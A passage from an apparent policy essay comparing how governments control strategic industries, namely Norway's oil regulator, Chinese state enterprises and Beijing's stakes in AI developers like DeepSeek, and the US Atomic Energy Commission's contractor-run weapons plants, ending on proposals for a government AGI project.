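Statoil did not learn enough from this. In May 2010, it lost control of a well at Gullfaks C, and the regulator found serious failures in planning and risk assessment that resembled those at Snorre A. The regulator ordered Statoil to commission an independent review of why it had not learned the earlier lessons. The regulator was independent and willing to publish its findings, but this had not been enough to change how the company planned its wells.

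In 2019, Norway's Auditor General criticized the regulator itself. It reported that the Petroleum Safety Authority (called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority since 2024) relied heavily on trust, did too little to check whether companies had corrected their faults, and was slow to use its stronger powers. Two of the four cases in the audit involved Equinor operations, one of them at Mongstad. In September 2020, a fire broke out at Equinor's gas plant near Hammerfest, probably because filters in a turbine's air intake had overheated. The authority again found breaches of the rules, and the plant did not restart until June 2022.

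Norway's safety record under this system is still much more open than that of the Soviet ministries. An outside body investigated the company, published its findings, and then had to answer to auditors itself.

### Where separation works

Development agencies have recommended the Norwegian model to oil producers around the world. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) assesses that advice by comparing how well the oil sector developed in ten countries, some with separate bodies for policy, business and regulation and some with one dominant body.

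They concluded that countries could succeed without separating business from regulation. Separation had worked in countries with both strong political competition and capable public institutions. Leaders without serious rivals often managed well with a single body for both functions, although this arrangement might not survive a change of regime. They thought it could be better to keep the functions together where skilled officials were scarce, until the country had trained more. They considered strong political competition with weak institutions the hardest case, because no one can control the whole industry but separate bodies are difficult to build. An earlier version, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, gives Nigeria as an example.

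Both conditions make practical sense. A country with 60 trained petroleum specialists can put all of them in one body or 20 in each of three, and 20 may be too few to question a foreign oil company's cost estimates. Political competition matters because a regulator needs outside support to defend its independence. If a president with no opposition tells the regulator to approve a field, an official who refuses has no one to turn to.

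Later research in Africa supports the point about skills. Hickey and Mohan's *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers* (2021) followed Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda as they adopted versions of the Norwegian model. The reforms were as likely to weaken these governments' ability to manage oil as to improve it. New agencies with high salaries took the best staff from the ministries, and the separate bodies struggled to coordinate. Where rival factions divided the ruling elite, the new bodies gave them more positions to fight over.

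The ten-country study is limited evidence about public control, however, because it measured success in the oil sector, and the earlier version explicitly leaves aside what concentrated power might mean for human welfare. Angola is the clearest example of how a single body can serve a country's rulers well without serving its citizens. *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012) describes how Angola's state company, Sonangol, acted as both policymaker and regulator. It bargained hard with foreign companies, kept accurate accounts and delivered a large share of the revenue to the state during decades of war. But it answered to the president's circle, corruption was widespread, and much of the population went without basic services.

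Ten countries are also too few to separate the effects of competition and capacity from everything else rich democracies have in common. Norway had experienced officials and an open political system before it found oil, and Thurber and Istad think these mattered more than how the oil sector was organized. The same officials might have done well under a different structure.

Separating a state oil company from its regulator also does not protect every part of the company. Brazil ran its oil industry through Petrobras until 1997, when it created an independent regulator. Brazil had competitive elections, and Petrobras was one of the most technically accomplished oil companies in the world. PESD, the Stanford energy program behind several of these studies, ranked it alongside Statoil among the best performers. In 2014, police and prosecutors began to uncover a cartel of construction companies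 that had overcharged Petrobras for years and shared the proceeds with its executives and with politicians, including members of the governing coalition. Petrobras wrote off about $2 billion in 2015 for the bribes. The regulator supervised the oil fields and was not responsible for the company's construction contracts.

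## China's state-owned enterprises and its stakes in AI companies

Norway's Conservatives made Statoil's power an election issue, won office, and took away much of the company's income. No Chinese politician could try this, because the Communist Party controls the state that owns China's state companies, picks the people who run them, and directs the investigators who arrest those people. China's state also owns far more than Norway's. At the end of 2025, its non-financial enterprises had assets of 430.7 trillion yuan (about $64 trillion), and the state's own equity in them was 115.3 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China reports progress in state-owned asset management* (2026).

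Provinces and cities own most of these enterprises. The central government owns about a hundred large groups, which produce most of the country's oil, gas and electricity. Many of them compete with one another and sell minority stakes on stock exchanges, unlike the factories under the Soviet ministries.

### Who picks the chairman

Around 2000, half a dozen agencies supervised the central enterprises. One approved investments, another watched operations, a third registered assets, and party departments helped choose the executives. In 2003 the government gave most of this work to the new State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as the shareholder. SASAC monitors the companies' accounts, arranges mergers and grades the executives every year. It started with 189 enterprises and had merged them into 98 by 2018.

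*Eldest Sons of the Republic* (Liu 2025) explains that the party's Organization Department chooses the leaders of the 50 or so most important central enterprises, a job that would normally fall to the board. These executives hold the rank of vice-minister. SASAC influences the choice through its annual grades and manages the leaders of the lower-ranking companies itself.

Each company also has a party committee, and the chairman of the board must serve as the committee's secretary. The committee discusses major decisions before the board votes on them. If a state power company wants to close a coal plant that loses money, the committee may decide to keep it open because the provincial government fears layoffs. The chairman then presents this view to the board, which includes other committee members. Minority shareholders can read the board's resolution, but they won't learn what the committee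 said or who called the chairman beforehand.

Beck and Brødsgaard (2022) interviewed managers and officials about the Party's role in state-owned enterprises for *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*. They concluded that it secures compliance and helps with long-term planning but probably won't make the companies more efficient. Party work also counts toward an executive's assessment. In July 2026 the state-assets regulator, SASAC, gave company heads their 2025 results for party-building, their boards and business performance, according to China's official legal newspaper, 法治日报 (*国务院国资委：上半年中央企业实现利润总额1.4万亿元*, 2026).

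A chairman with so many goals is hard to reward. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that large bonuses work well when a manager has a single goal that the owner can measure, but if the bonus depends on only one of several goals, the manager will neglect the others. An oil executive paid a bonus for profit alone, for example, would have little reason to hold emergency stocks. Liu argues that the party deals with this by offering political promotion to executives whose companies matter to national security, and higher pay to other executives. Between 2003 and 2018, leaders of the security-related companies moved to party or government posts at nearly six times the rate of the others.

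Miao Wei's career shows how close company and government can be. He ran the state carmaker Dongfeng from 1999. In 2005 he became party secretary of Wuhan, where Dongfeng has its headquarters, and in 2008 he joined the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as a vice-minister. He became minister in 2010, with authority over the rules for carmakers. Such moves have become less common. By Liu's measure, exchanges between state-owned companies and other official bodies fell from 39.5 percent of new leaders in Hu Jintao's first term to 24.2 percent in Xi Jinping's.

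The leadership can therefore achieve a great deal without formal orders. When revenues fell in 2013, executives at several central enterprises responded to a call for pay cuts, and those at one shipbuilding group gave up more than 30 percent of their pay. Leutert (2018) argues in *Firm Control* that Xi has tightened control of the companies mostly with instruments he inherited, such as appointments, party committees and campaigns.

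The public sees much less of this. The government has sorted the central enterprises into categories that affect how it judges their leaders, but it has not published the list. Company registration is also a poor guide to ownership. *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (Hsieh and Song 2015) found that almost half of the industrial companies the state controlled in 2007 were registered as some kind of private company. Private owners can also hold companies in the state's name. The paper cites a newspaper report that a large shadow bank in Chongqing, legally owned by the local government, really belonged to an associate of the city's party secretary.

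### Keeping the large, closing the small

The title of Hsieh and Song's study comes from a party slogan of the late 1990s. Officials merged large state companies into conglomerates that were supposed to make a profit, and they closed or sold many smaller ones. Five groups took over state steelmaking, for example. Hsieh and Song used the government's industrial survey to trace what had happened by 2007 to the companies that the state owned in 1998:

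| Outcome by 2007 | Companies | Their workers in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 38,100 | 15.1 million |
| Privatized | 5,000 | 3.2 million |
| Still state-owned | 7,600 | 12.7 million |

The companies that the state kept produced about 60 percent as much per worker as comparable private companies in 1998 and about 75 percent as much by 2007. Layoffs must explain part of the gain, because these companies cut their workforce from 12.7 million to 9.3 million.

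State companies used capital much less well than private ones. If a private company with 100 million yuan of plant and equipment added 50 million yuan of value a year, an average state company in the same industry with the same equipment would have added about 17 million in 1998 and 24 million in 2007. Cheap loans from state banks could produce a gap like this by softening budget constraints, even in companies that now had shareholders and profit targets.

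The companies the state sold improved about as much as the ones it kept. Pressure to make a profit may therefore have mattered more than the change of owner, but officials chose which companies to sell, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership. The gap in output per worker narrowed for large state companies but widened for small ones.

Hsieh and Song estimate that reorganized and newly founded state companies contributed 21 percent of China's industrial growth between 1998 and 2007, and 18 percent over the next five years. Private companies accounted for most of the rest. This is a better record than critics of state ownership would predict, but after 2007 the state companies' output per worker improved more slowly, and their output per unit of capital improved little further.

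Official figures since then are harder to interpret. The central enterprises earned 12.7 trillion yuan before tax between 2021 and 2025, while their assets grew from 68.8 to 95 trillion, according to *央企资产总额突破95万亿元* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. They therefore earned about 3 percent of assets a year. The return on the state's own money was higher because lenders financed much of the total. Output per worker grew by 7.1 percent a year, but without a matching figure for private companies, we cannot tell whether the gap that Hsieh and Song measured has closed. 戴 and 赵 (2026), in *前8个月中央企业实现利润总额1.8万亿元*, report profits of 1.8 trillion yuan for the first eight months of 2026 on assets of 99.3 trillion, so the return has not obviously risen this year.

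Little of this profit reaches citizens directly. From 1994 to 2007 the central enterprises paid the state no dividends, and the government has since put most of the dividends it collects back into state enterprises. Norway, by contrast, puts its oil income into a fund that publishes its accounts.

### The oil company and the security chief

Zhou Yongkang joined the oil industry in the 1960s and ran the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), the largest state oil company, from 1996 to 1998. He then became party secretary of Sichuan province, minister of public security and, in 2007, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who run the country. His responsibilities there included the police, prosecutors and courts.

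Zhou's former subordinates had meanwhile risen through the oil company. Jiang Jiemin took charge of CNPC in 2006. According to the court that later sentenced Zhou, he told Jiang and a Sichuan official to help the businesses of Zhou's relatives and friends, who made 2.14 billion yuan in illegal profits while the state lost 1.49 billion yuan.

In March 2013 the party put Jiang in charge of SASAC, which represents the state as owner of every central enterprise, including the one he had been running. Investigators detained him within six months. The Organization Department, which is supposed to know more about Chinese executives than anyone, had either missed what Jiang was doing or known and promoted him anyway.

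The party announced its investigation of Zhou in July 2014, after he had retired. A court tried him in secret, because one of the charges involved state secrets, and sentenced him to life in prison in June 2015. Jiang got 16 years that October. Zhou's court found that he and his family had taken bribes worth about 130 million yuan. Reuters had reported in 2014 that investigators had seized at least 90 billion yuan of assets from his relatives and associates, nearly 700 times as much. Some of that money may have come from legitimate business, but outsiders couldn't check because the trial was secret, and the citizens who nominally own CNPC never got a full account of who had profited from it.

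### The Railway Ministry and the Wenzhou crash

Until 2013 China's Railway Ministry made transport policy, built the lines, ran the trains and enforced the safety rules. For most of its history it also had its own police, prosecutors and courts. Liu Zhijun, the minister from 2003, used these powers to build the world's largest high-speed network in a few years. The party removed him in February 2011 on suspicion of corruption. A court later found that he had taken 64.6 million yuan in bribes over 25 years. It also found that he had helped a businesswoman, Ding Yuxin, who made about 2 billion yuan by arranging railway contracts for other companies.

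Investigators had pursued Liu over the money, and his removal didn't prompt anyone to check the equipment he had bought. On the evening of July 23, 2011, lightning struck the line near Wenzhou, in eastern China, and blew a fuse in a signaling unit. A safe design would have turned the signals red, but this unit kept sending the last information it had received before the fault, which was that the track was clear. A train passed a green signal and hit a slow-moving train ahead at almost 100 kilometers an hour. Four carriages fell from a viaduct. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

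The next day, workers broke up part of the wreck with excavators and buried it. Photographs spread on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and millions of people accused the ministry of destroying evidence. The party's propaganda officials told newspapers to stop investigating, and some editors threw out pages they had already prepared. But the government made several concessions. Workers dug up the wreckage, the families' compensation rose from about 500,000 yuan to 915,000, and railway officials left the investigating team after critics objected that the ministry was investigating itself.

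The team published its report that December, five months after the crash. Britain's tribunal took twice as long to report on Aberfan. The report described the flaw in the signaling unit and found that the ministry had let a state-owned design institute supply the unit without proper trials. It blamed 54 people, including Liu, who was already in custody.

In 2013 the government abolished the Ministry of Railways. It created a state corporation to run the trains and a National Railway Administration, under the Ministry of Transport, to regulate safety. The split resembles Norway's separation of functions, but the corporation ranked as a full ministry and the regulator only as a vice-ministry. Because Chinese officials defer to rank, the regulator has more difficulty giving the corporation orders. Still, the high-speed network has since grown several times over without another crash on the scale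 of Wenzhou.

### Discipline from above

Chinese officials can face far harsher punishment for failure than Western ones do. Lord Robens kept his post at the Coal Board, and Jean-Yves Haberer of Crédit Lyonnais got a suspended sentence. Zhou will probably die in prison, as will Liu, whose suspended death sentence was commuted to life imprisonment in 2015.

Many observers see such cases as purges. Investigators moved against Zhou only after he had left the Standing Committee and Xi had taken over. Zhou had also been an ally of Bo Xilai, a rival of Xi's whom the party expelled in 2012. But Liu lost his post under Xi's predecessor, and Xi's campaign has punished more than a million people, most of them too junior to threaten anyone. In a 2018 study, the political scientists Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu found that the campaign largely targeted corruption. They also found that ties to Xi apparently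 protected officials from investigation, while ties to other Standing Committee members gave no special protection.

The two explanations are compatible, because an official can be guilty and also belong to the losing side. The later cases suggest that disciplining officials has not fixed how they are appointed. Xiao Yaqing, who headed SASAC from 2016 to 2019, lost his post in a corruption inquiry in 2022, after Xi had been choosing the country's senior officials for a decade.

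Who can start an investigation matters for public control. A Norwegian newspaper exposed Statoil's payments in Iran, and the company's chairman and chief executive left within weeks. In China, the party decides whom to investigate, when to begin and how much to publish, so its discipline makes managers accountable to party leaders. After the 2011 Wenzhou train crash, the public got some of what it wanted because anger spread on Weibo faster than officials could suppress it, but the government has since tightened its control of Weibo.

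### Steering AI developers

With this much power over companies, Beijing could presumably take over an AI developer, but so far it has left the leading ones in private hands. These include the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and younger firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that a government with so many ways to influence a company has less need to own it.

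Registration is the most direct of these. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must register any generative AI service that could sway public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard directed developers to write at least 2,000 test questions and show that their model gave acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

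The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the registration system, can therefore keep a model off the Chinese market without owning shares in its developer. It has less control over what happens inside the laboratory, because the 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The rules would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and running it internally.

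The state is also a major customer. Central enterprises alone buy more than 15 trillion yuan of goods and services a year, according to the state broadcaster. After DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, local governments and state companies across China rushed to install its models. SASAC has pushed the central enterprises to build more computing capacity, and the Cairo Review reports that the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services. A private laboratory that depends on state customers and state data centers has good reason to listen to officials.

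The Chinese government has also taken golden shares, which it calls special management shares, in parts of the big internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed entity paid about 2 million yuan for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats, which went to an official from the Cyberspace Administration. The company behind Weibo has disclosed a similar arrangement, in which the state's 1 percent comes with a veto over certain decisions about content and future fundraising. These shares earn the state almost nothing, but they let an official sit in when managers discuss what hundreds of millions of people will see.

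### DeepSeek's new shareholders

In early 2025 the government launched a National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan. By June 2026 the fund was in talks to join the first outside investment in DeepSeek. Until then, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had financed the company through his hedge fund.

Company records showed in July that the national fund had bought only about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek after the talks, while a partnership of other investors, with Tencent as the largest, owned 8.52 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang kept control by leading the round himself.

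The national fund got better terms than the other investors, who had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes, and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. These details come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The fund's 0.28 percent stake is too small to win a vote, but the fund may hear things that the other investors do not.

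State investors put in far more that autumn, supplying 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round, compared with 2 percent of the first. The national fund invested only another 1 billion yuan. Most of the state's money came from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. By November 20 the partnership for this round owned 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

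The 27 percent is a share of the new money, not of the company. If state investors own 27 percent of a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, they own about 4.7 percent of the company. The national fund's first purchase would bring the total to about 5 percent, roughly the stake OpenAI discussed giving the US government. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms of the second round, so it is unclear whether these investors can vote.

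In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang 2026), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares the Chinese state to the owner of a digital platform. The state attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. Alibaba similarly ties AI startups to its computers by making part of its investment in them as credit for its cloud service. Zhang thinks it would be naive to see the national fund's investment as simple support for a national champion.

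On this reading, the state invests in DeepSeek to connect it with the rest of the industry. The national fund's money came from the third of China's big semiconductor funds, which was meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips. DeepSeek's V4 models reportedly run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Because developers around the world use DeepSeek's models, each one that works well on Ascend increases demand for Chinese hardware.

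Zhang was writing before the deal closed, and the deal's terms partly support this reading, since a government that wanted to own a champion would have bought more than 0.28 percent. DeepSeek's planned purchases fit the reading less well, because some of the money from China's state companies will probably go toward American chips. DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partly because Nvidia's chips kept getting more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million.

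Beijing now has the conflict of interest that Zhang warns Washington about. Its state-owned telephone companies own part of DeepSeek, and its internet regulator decides whether DeepSeek's models can go on sale. China's earlier semiconductor funds are another reason for caution, because the head of the largest came under investigation for corruption in 2022. Zhang acknowledges the waste and corruption in those funds but thinks China's strategy has changed since then.

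### The case against a takeover

The Cairo Review argues that a full takeover could ruin what Beijing wants from its AI developers. The best laboratories need elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, paying customers and the freedom to try unusual designs. A nationalized laboratory might lose its best people and spend its time reporting to officials, and could then fall behind even with priority access to the state's computers.

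China's industrial record only partly supports this forecast. Hsieh and Song found that state companies founded after 1998 produced about as much per worker as private ones. But AI researchers can take their knowledge to a rival in California more easily than steelworkers can. The state can make leaving harder, and the press reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such restrictions might keep current researchers in China but discourage new ones from joining.

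China's leaders appear to share the worry. The Review notes that their policy documents repeatedly address pay, recruitment and support for private firms. It predicts that they would consider tougher measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or if there were a war over Taiwan. They might also act if an American laboratory crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese companies moved their computing beyond Beijing's reach. Even then, the Review predicts that the government would tighten licensing, require access for itself and give managers direct instructions before changing any company's ownership.

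## The US Atomic Energy Commission and its contractor-run laboratories

The United States was less hesitant to take over nuclear technology than Beijing has been with AI. In 1946 Congress made it illegal for companies to own plutonium or the large plants that produced it. For almost three decades, a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the bomb industry, hired companies and universities to run it, and judged its safety.

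People who want a "Manhattan Project" for AI are referring to the wartime Army program that built the first atomic bombs. That program had very little oversight. Its chief, General Leslie Groves, briefed Harry Truman on it after Truman became president in April 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*. The postwar system was an attempt to improve oversight.

### A state monopoly run by companies

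The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Army's nuclear program to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act entitled private owners to just compensation, but few had property to give up because the government had paid for nearly all the plants. An AI developer financed by private investors would cost far more to acquire.

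Formally, American politicians had more control over the Commission than British ministers had over the Coal Board. The president decided each year how much bomb material to produce and whether to keep making weapons. The Act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. At most five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", and all legislation on atomic energy went through it.

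The Commission employed few of the people who did the work. It relied on contractor-operated facilities, plants and laboratories that the government owned and a private company or university ran under contract. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. General Electric ran Hanford, which made plutonium in Washington State. Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that turned plutonium into bomb parts from 1952. The government got experienced managers and scientists without fitting them into civil-service pay scales.

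In return, the contractors wanted protection from the risks. A typical contract reimbursed the operator's costs and added a fee. Suppose a plant costs $100 million a year to run and the fee is $5 million. If careless handling of waste adds $10 million to the costs, the government pays $115 million instead of $105 million, and the contractor still earns $5 million. The contractor earns less only if officials notice the carelessness and reduce the fee. At Rocky Flats the fee depended on "subjective performance ratings", and the Department of Energy acknowledges that the contractors had little financial risk. From 1957, the Price-Anderson Act also let the government cover contractors' liability to the public for nuclear accidents. Some contractors had motives other than profit, and AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory for more than 40 years without making one.

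### Secrets kept from patients and lawyers

The 1946 Act made all information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials secret unless the Commission decided to release it. Anyone who disclosed it intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Some of this secrecy was necessary, but it also let officials hide things that would merely have embarrassed them.

The *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, gives the example of a paper that the Commission kept secret. Shortly before and after the end of the war, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. In February 1947 one of the Commission's declassification officers reviewed the paper, which covered two of these patients. The officer feared "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity,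 but did not warn that the Soviet Union could learn anything from the paper.

That year the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, ruled in letters that experiments needed the patient's informed consent and some hope of benefit to the patient. All 17 earlier plutonium injections broke these rules. The Commission would declassify only experiments that met the new standard, so a rule meant to protect patients gave it a reason to keep the injections secret. The main report on them was not available to the public until 1971.

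President Clinton had appointed the Advisory Committee after newspapers revived the story in 1993. It identified about 4,000 radiation experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body and probably harmed no one. The research also helped doctors treat thyroid cancer and find tumors. But the committee found that agencies generally did little to enforce their own rules on consent. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes its judgment that the radiation probably did less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public.

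Secrecy also weakened the Joint Committee. Its 18 members could see what the Commission was doing, but they could not ask an independent scientist or a newspaper to check it. Their influence in Congress came partly from knowing things their colleagues did not. Most members also wanted more bombs and reactors. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

### Iodine over Hanford

Hanford's workers made plutonium by irradiating uranium in reactors and dissolving it in acid. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so letting the uranium sit for a few months before dissolving it makes the process much safer. During the rush to build bombs, workers had less time to wait. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, according to the Advisory Committee,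 compared with an official estimate of fewer than 30 curies from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Officials knew that the iodine might be reaching farms. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist to local farms, where he posed as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. He held a radiation detector to the animals' thyroids while the agents distracted the farmers.

The Commission quickly cut Hanford's iodine emissions after it took over in 1947. Its advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer justified, and by 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

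Then, on December 3, 1949, Hanford released a large amount of iodine on purpose. The Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants from their emissions, and Hanford's normal emissions had become too low for a useful test. Workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. A quarter of the iodine-131 is left after 16 days, compared with less than one part in 2,000 after 90. Workers also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust.

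This "Green Run" released about 8,000 curies of iodine. Much of it settled nearby because the air stagnated, and readings on some vegetation reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. The Air Force, the Commission and General Electric had agreed to the test at a meeting in October, and no one outside the program had a chance to object. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's own radiation safety division, recalled making the final decision to go ahead even though the weather did not meet the plan's requirements. He said nobody had pressured him.

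The Advisory Committee thought the Green Run had limited effects on health, since it was only about 1 percent of Hanford's releases in the peak years, but found little sign that the Air Force had learned much from it. Residents found out in 1986, when activists' requests led the Energy Department to release 19,000 pages of documents about Hanford. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tells of '40s Radiation in Northwest* (1990) reported that in July 1990 the energy secretary, James Watkins, acknowledged for the first time that the 1940s releases could have made people in the region ill.

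### The regulator that stopped at the weapons plants

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Commission then had to both encourage the industry and decide whether its reactors were safe. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When it had the estimate updated in the mid-1960s, the worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. The Commission did not release the new findings until 1973. It had probably already lost much of its credibility through secrecy about fallout from bomb tests, as *Security Classification of Information* argues.

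The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors in January 1975, while the weapons plants and laboratories went to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Commercial reactors now had an independent regulator, but it had almost no authority over the weapons plants, which the government continued to oversee itself.

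In the mid-1990s, the National Academies noted that an advisory committee was still considering whether outsiders should regulate the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The committee recommended outside regulation, but the department dropped the idea in 1999 after a few pilot projects.

### The FBI raids a government plant

In 1959 workers at Rocky Flats discovered that drums of radioactive waste were leaking into an open field, but plant officials did not admit this until 1970, after wind had carried contaminated soil toward Denver. Rockwell International replaced Dow as operator in 1975. For much of the next 15 years, the Energy Department had the equivalent of two full-time employees overseeing the plant's environmental record, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. Congress had exempted the department from the federal workplace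 safety rules that private factories had to follow.

The department had long argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the ordinary law on hazardous waste as well. In 1984 environmental groups defeated this argument in a case about a plant in Tennessee, which opened the plants to oversight by other agencies. On June 6, 1989, after a two-year investigation, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, which never made bomb parts again. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they also searched the Energy Department office that supervised the plant.

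Investigators suspected Rockwell of secretly burning waste in an incinerator that was supposed to be closed, and of dumping polluted water at night to hide it. Prosecutors decided they could not prove the most serious allegations. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and paid $18.5 million, which was $4 million less than it had earned from the plant during the years of the offenses, 1987 to 1989.

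The grand jurors had wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from the Energy Department, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), but prosecutors had been negotiating the plea for months without telling the jurors. No individual faced charges. A House subcommittee accused the Justice Department of being too lenient, while the department called the deal "an appropriate exercise of prosecutorial discretion" (Los Angeles Times, 1993). In 2016 Dow and Rockwell settled a lawsuit by the plant's neighbors for $375 million. The government had indemnified the companies, so the public paid for that too.

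By the time of the raid, Congress had created another overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It did so in 1988, after Chernobyl drew attention to a graphite reactor still running at Hanford. The Board's experts can inspect the weapons plants, demand documents and hold hearings. They can send recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must publicly accept or reject them. If the experts find an imminent or severe danger, they must tell the president as well. But the Board cannot fine a contractor, stop a plant from opening or shut one down. It also depends on the Department of Energy for information. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the Board's access to its sites and staff, and Congress had to pass a law the next year to restore that access.

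### The bill

The Energy Department estimates that cleaning up its 15 remaining sites could take another 75 years and cost $641 billion to $840 billion, according to *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. That is roughly $5,000 to $6,000 per American household. Some of the waste comes from energy research, but much of it comes from making bombs, and the government left that cleanup for later taxpayers to fund.

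Even these figures are uncertain. Auditors approved the department's accounts except for the cleanup estimates at Hanford, Savannah River and two other operations, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). GAO also thinks mixing more of Hanford's less radioactive waste with a cement-like grout could save up to $210 billion.

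Rocky Flats shows how much the contract matters. The department once expected the cleanup there to take 65 years and cost more than $36 billion. In 1995 it hired Kaiser-Hill, tied 85 percent of the company's fee to measurable results, and later added rewards for finishing early. Kaiser-Hill finished in 2005 at a cost of about $7 billion. The cost was low partly because regulators let the company leave some contamination deep underground, but the old kind of contract would have given it little reason to hurry. GAO's *DOE Contracting* found in August 2026 that cleanup contractors elsewhere still partly oversee their own performance.

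### Locks, laboratories and civilian custody

The same system kept nuclear weapons under political control during the most dangerous years of the Cold War. In 1948 military leaders asked Truman for custody of the bombs, but he refused and left them with the civilian Commission. Eisenhower moved most of the weapons to the armed forces during the 1950s, when commanders wanted them ready for immediate use. By then the laboratories were working on a technical substitute for civilian custody.

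In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who traveled with them, took up the problem with engineers at Sandia, who developed a lock that kept a bomb from working until someone entered a code. The committee pressed President Kennedy, who ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. In this case, secret oversight worked as Congress had intended. The legislators had access, a scientist to advise them and a laboratory that could build what they asked for.

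The laboratories were also successful. In 1952 the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly because critics thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two competed for decades and checked each other's designs, although the same government owned both. Other Commission laboratories became leading centers of physics, medicine and computing. Their record is evidence against the claim that a state-owned laboratory must fall behind, but they had large government budgets, universities and companies to manage them, and no private rivals bidding for their bomb designers.

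### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not let a startup control a technology that could decide a war. He imagined the leading laboratories and cloud companies joining the government in something like a defense contract, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. This arrangement resembles the contractor-run laboratories more than a takeover of the companies' shares. He relied mainly on the military chain of command and existing constitutional checks to protect against abuse. In 1946, Congress thought these were not enough for nuclear weapons and added a civilian commission and a committee with a legal right to information.

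In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority for AI in defense supply chains. This would give the companies public money while leaving them privately owned. The commission named no safety regulator and did not say who would pay if a model caused great damage. It also did not settle whether a single project would be safer than several.

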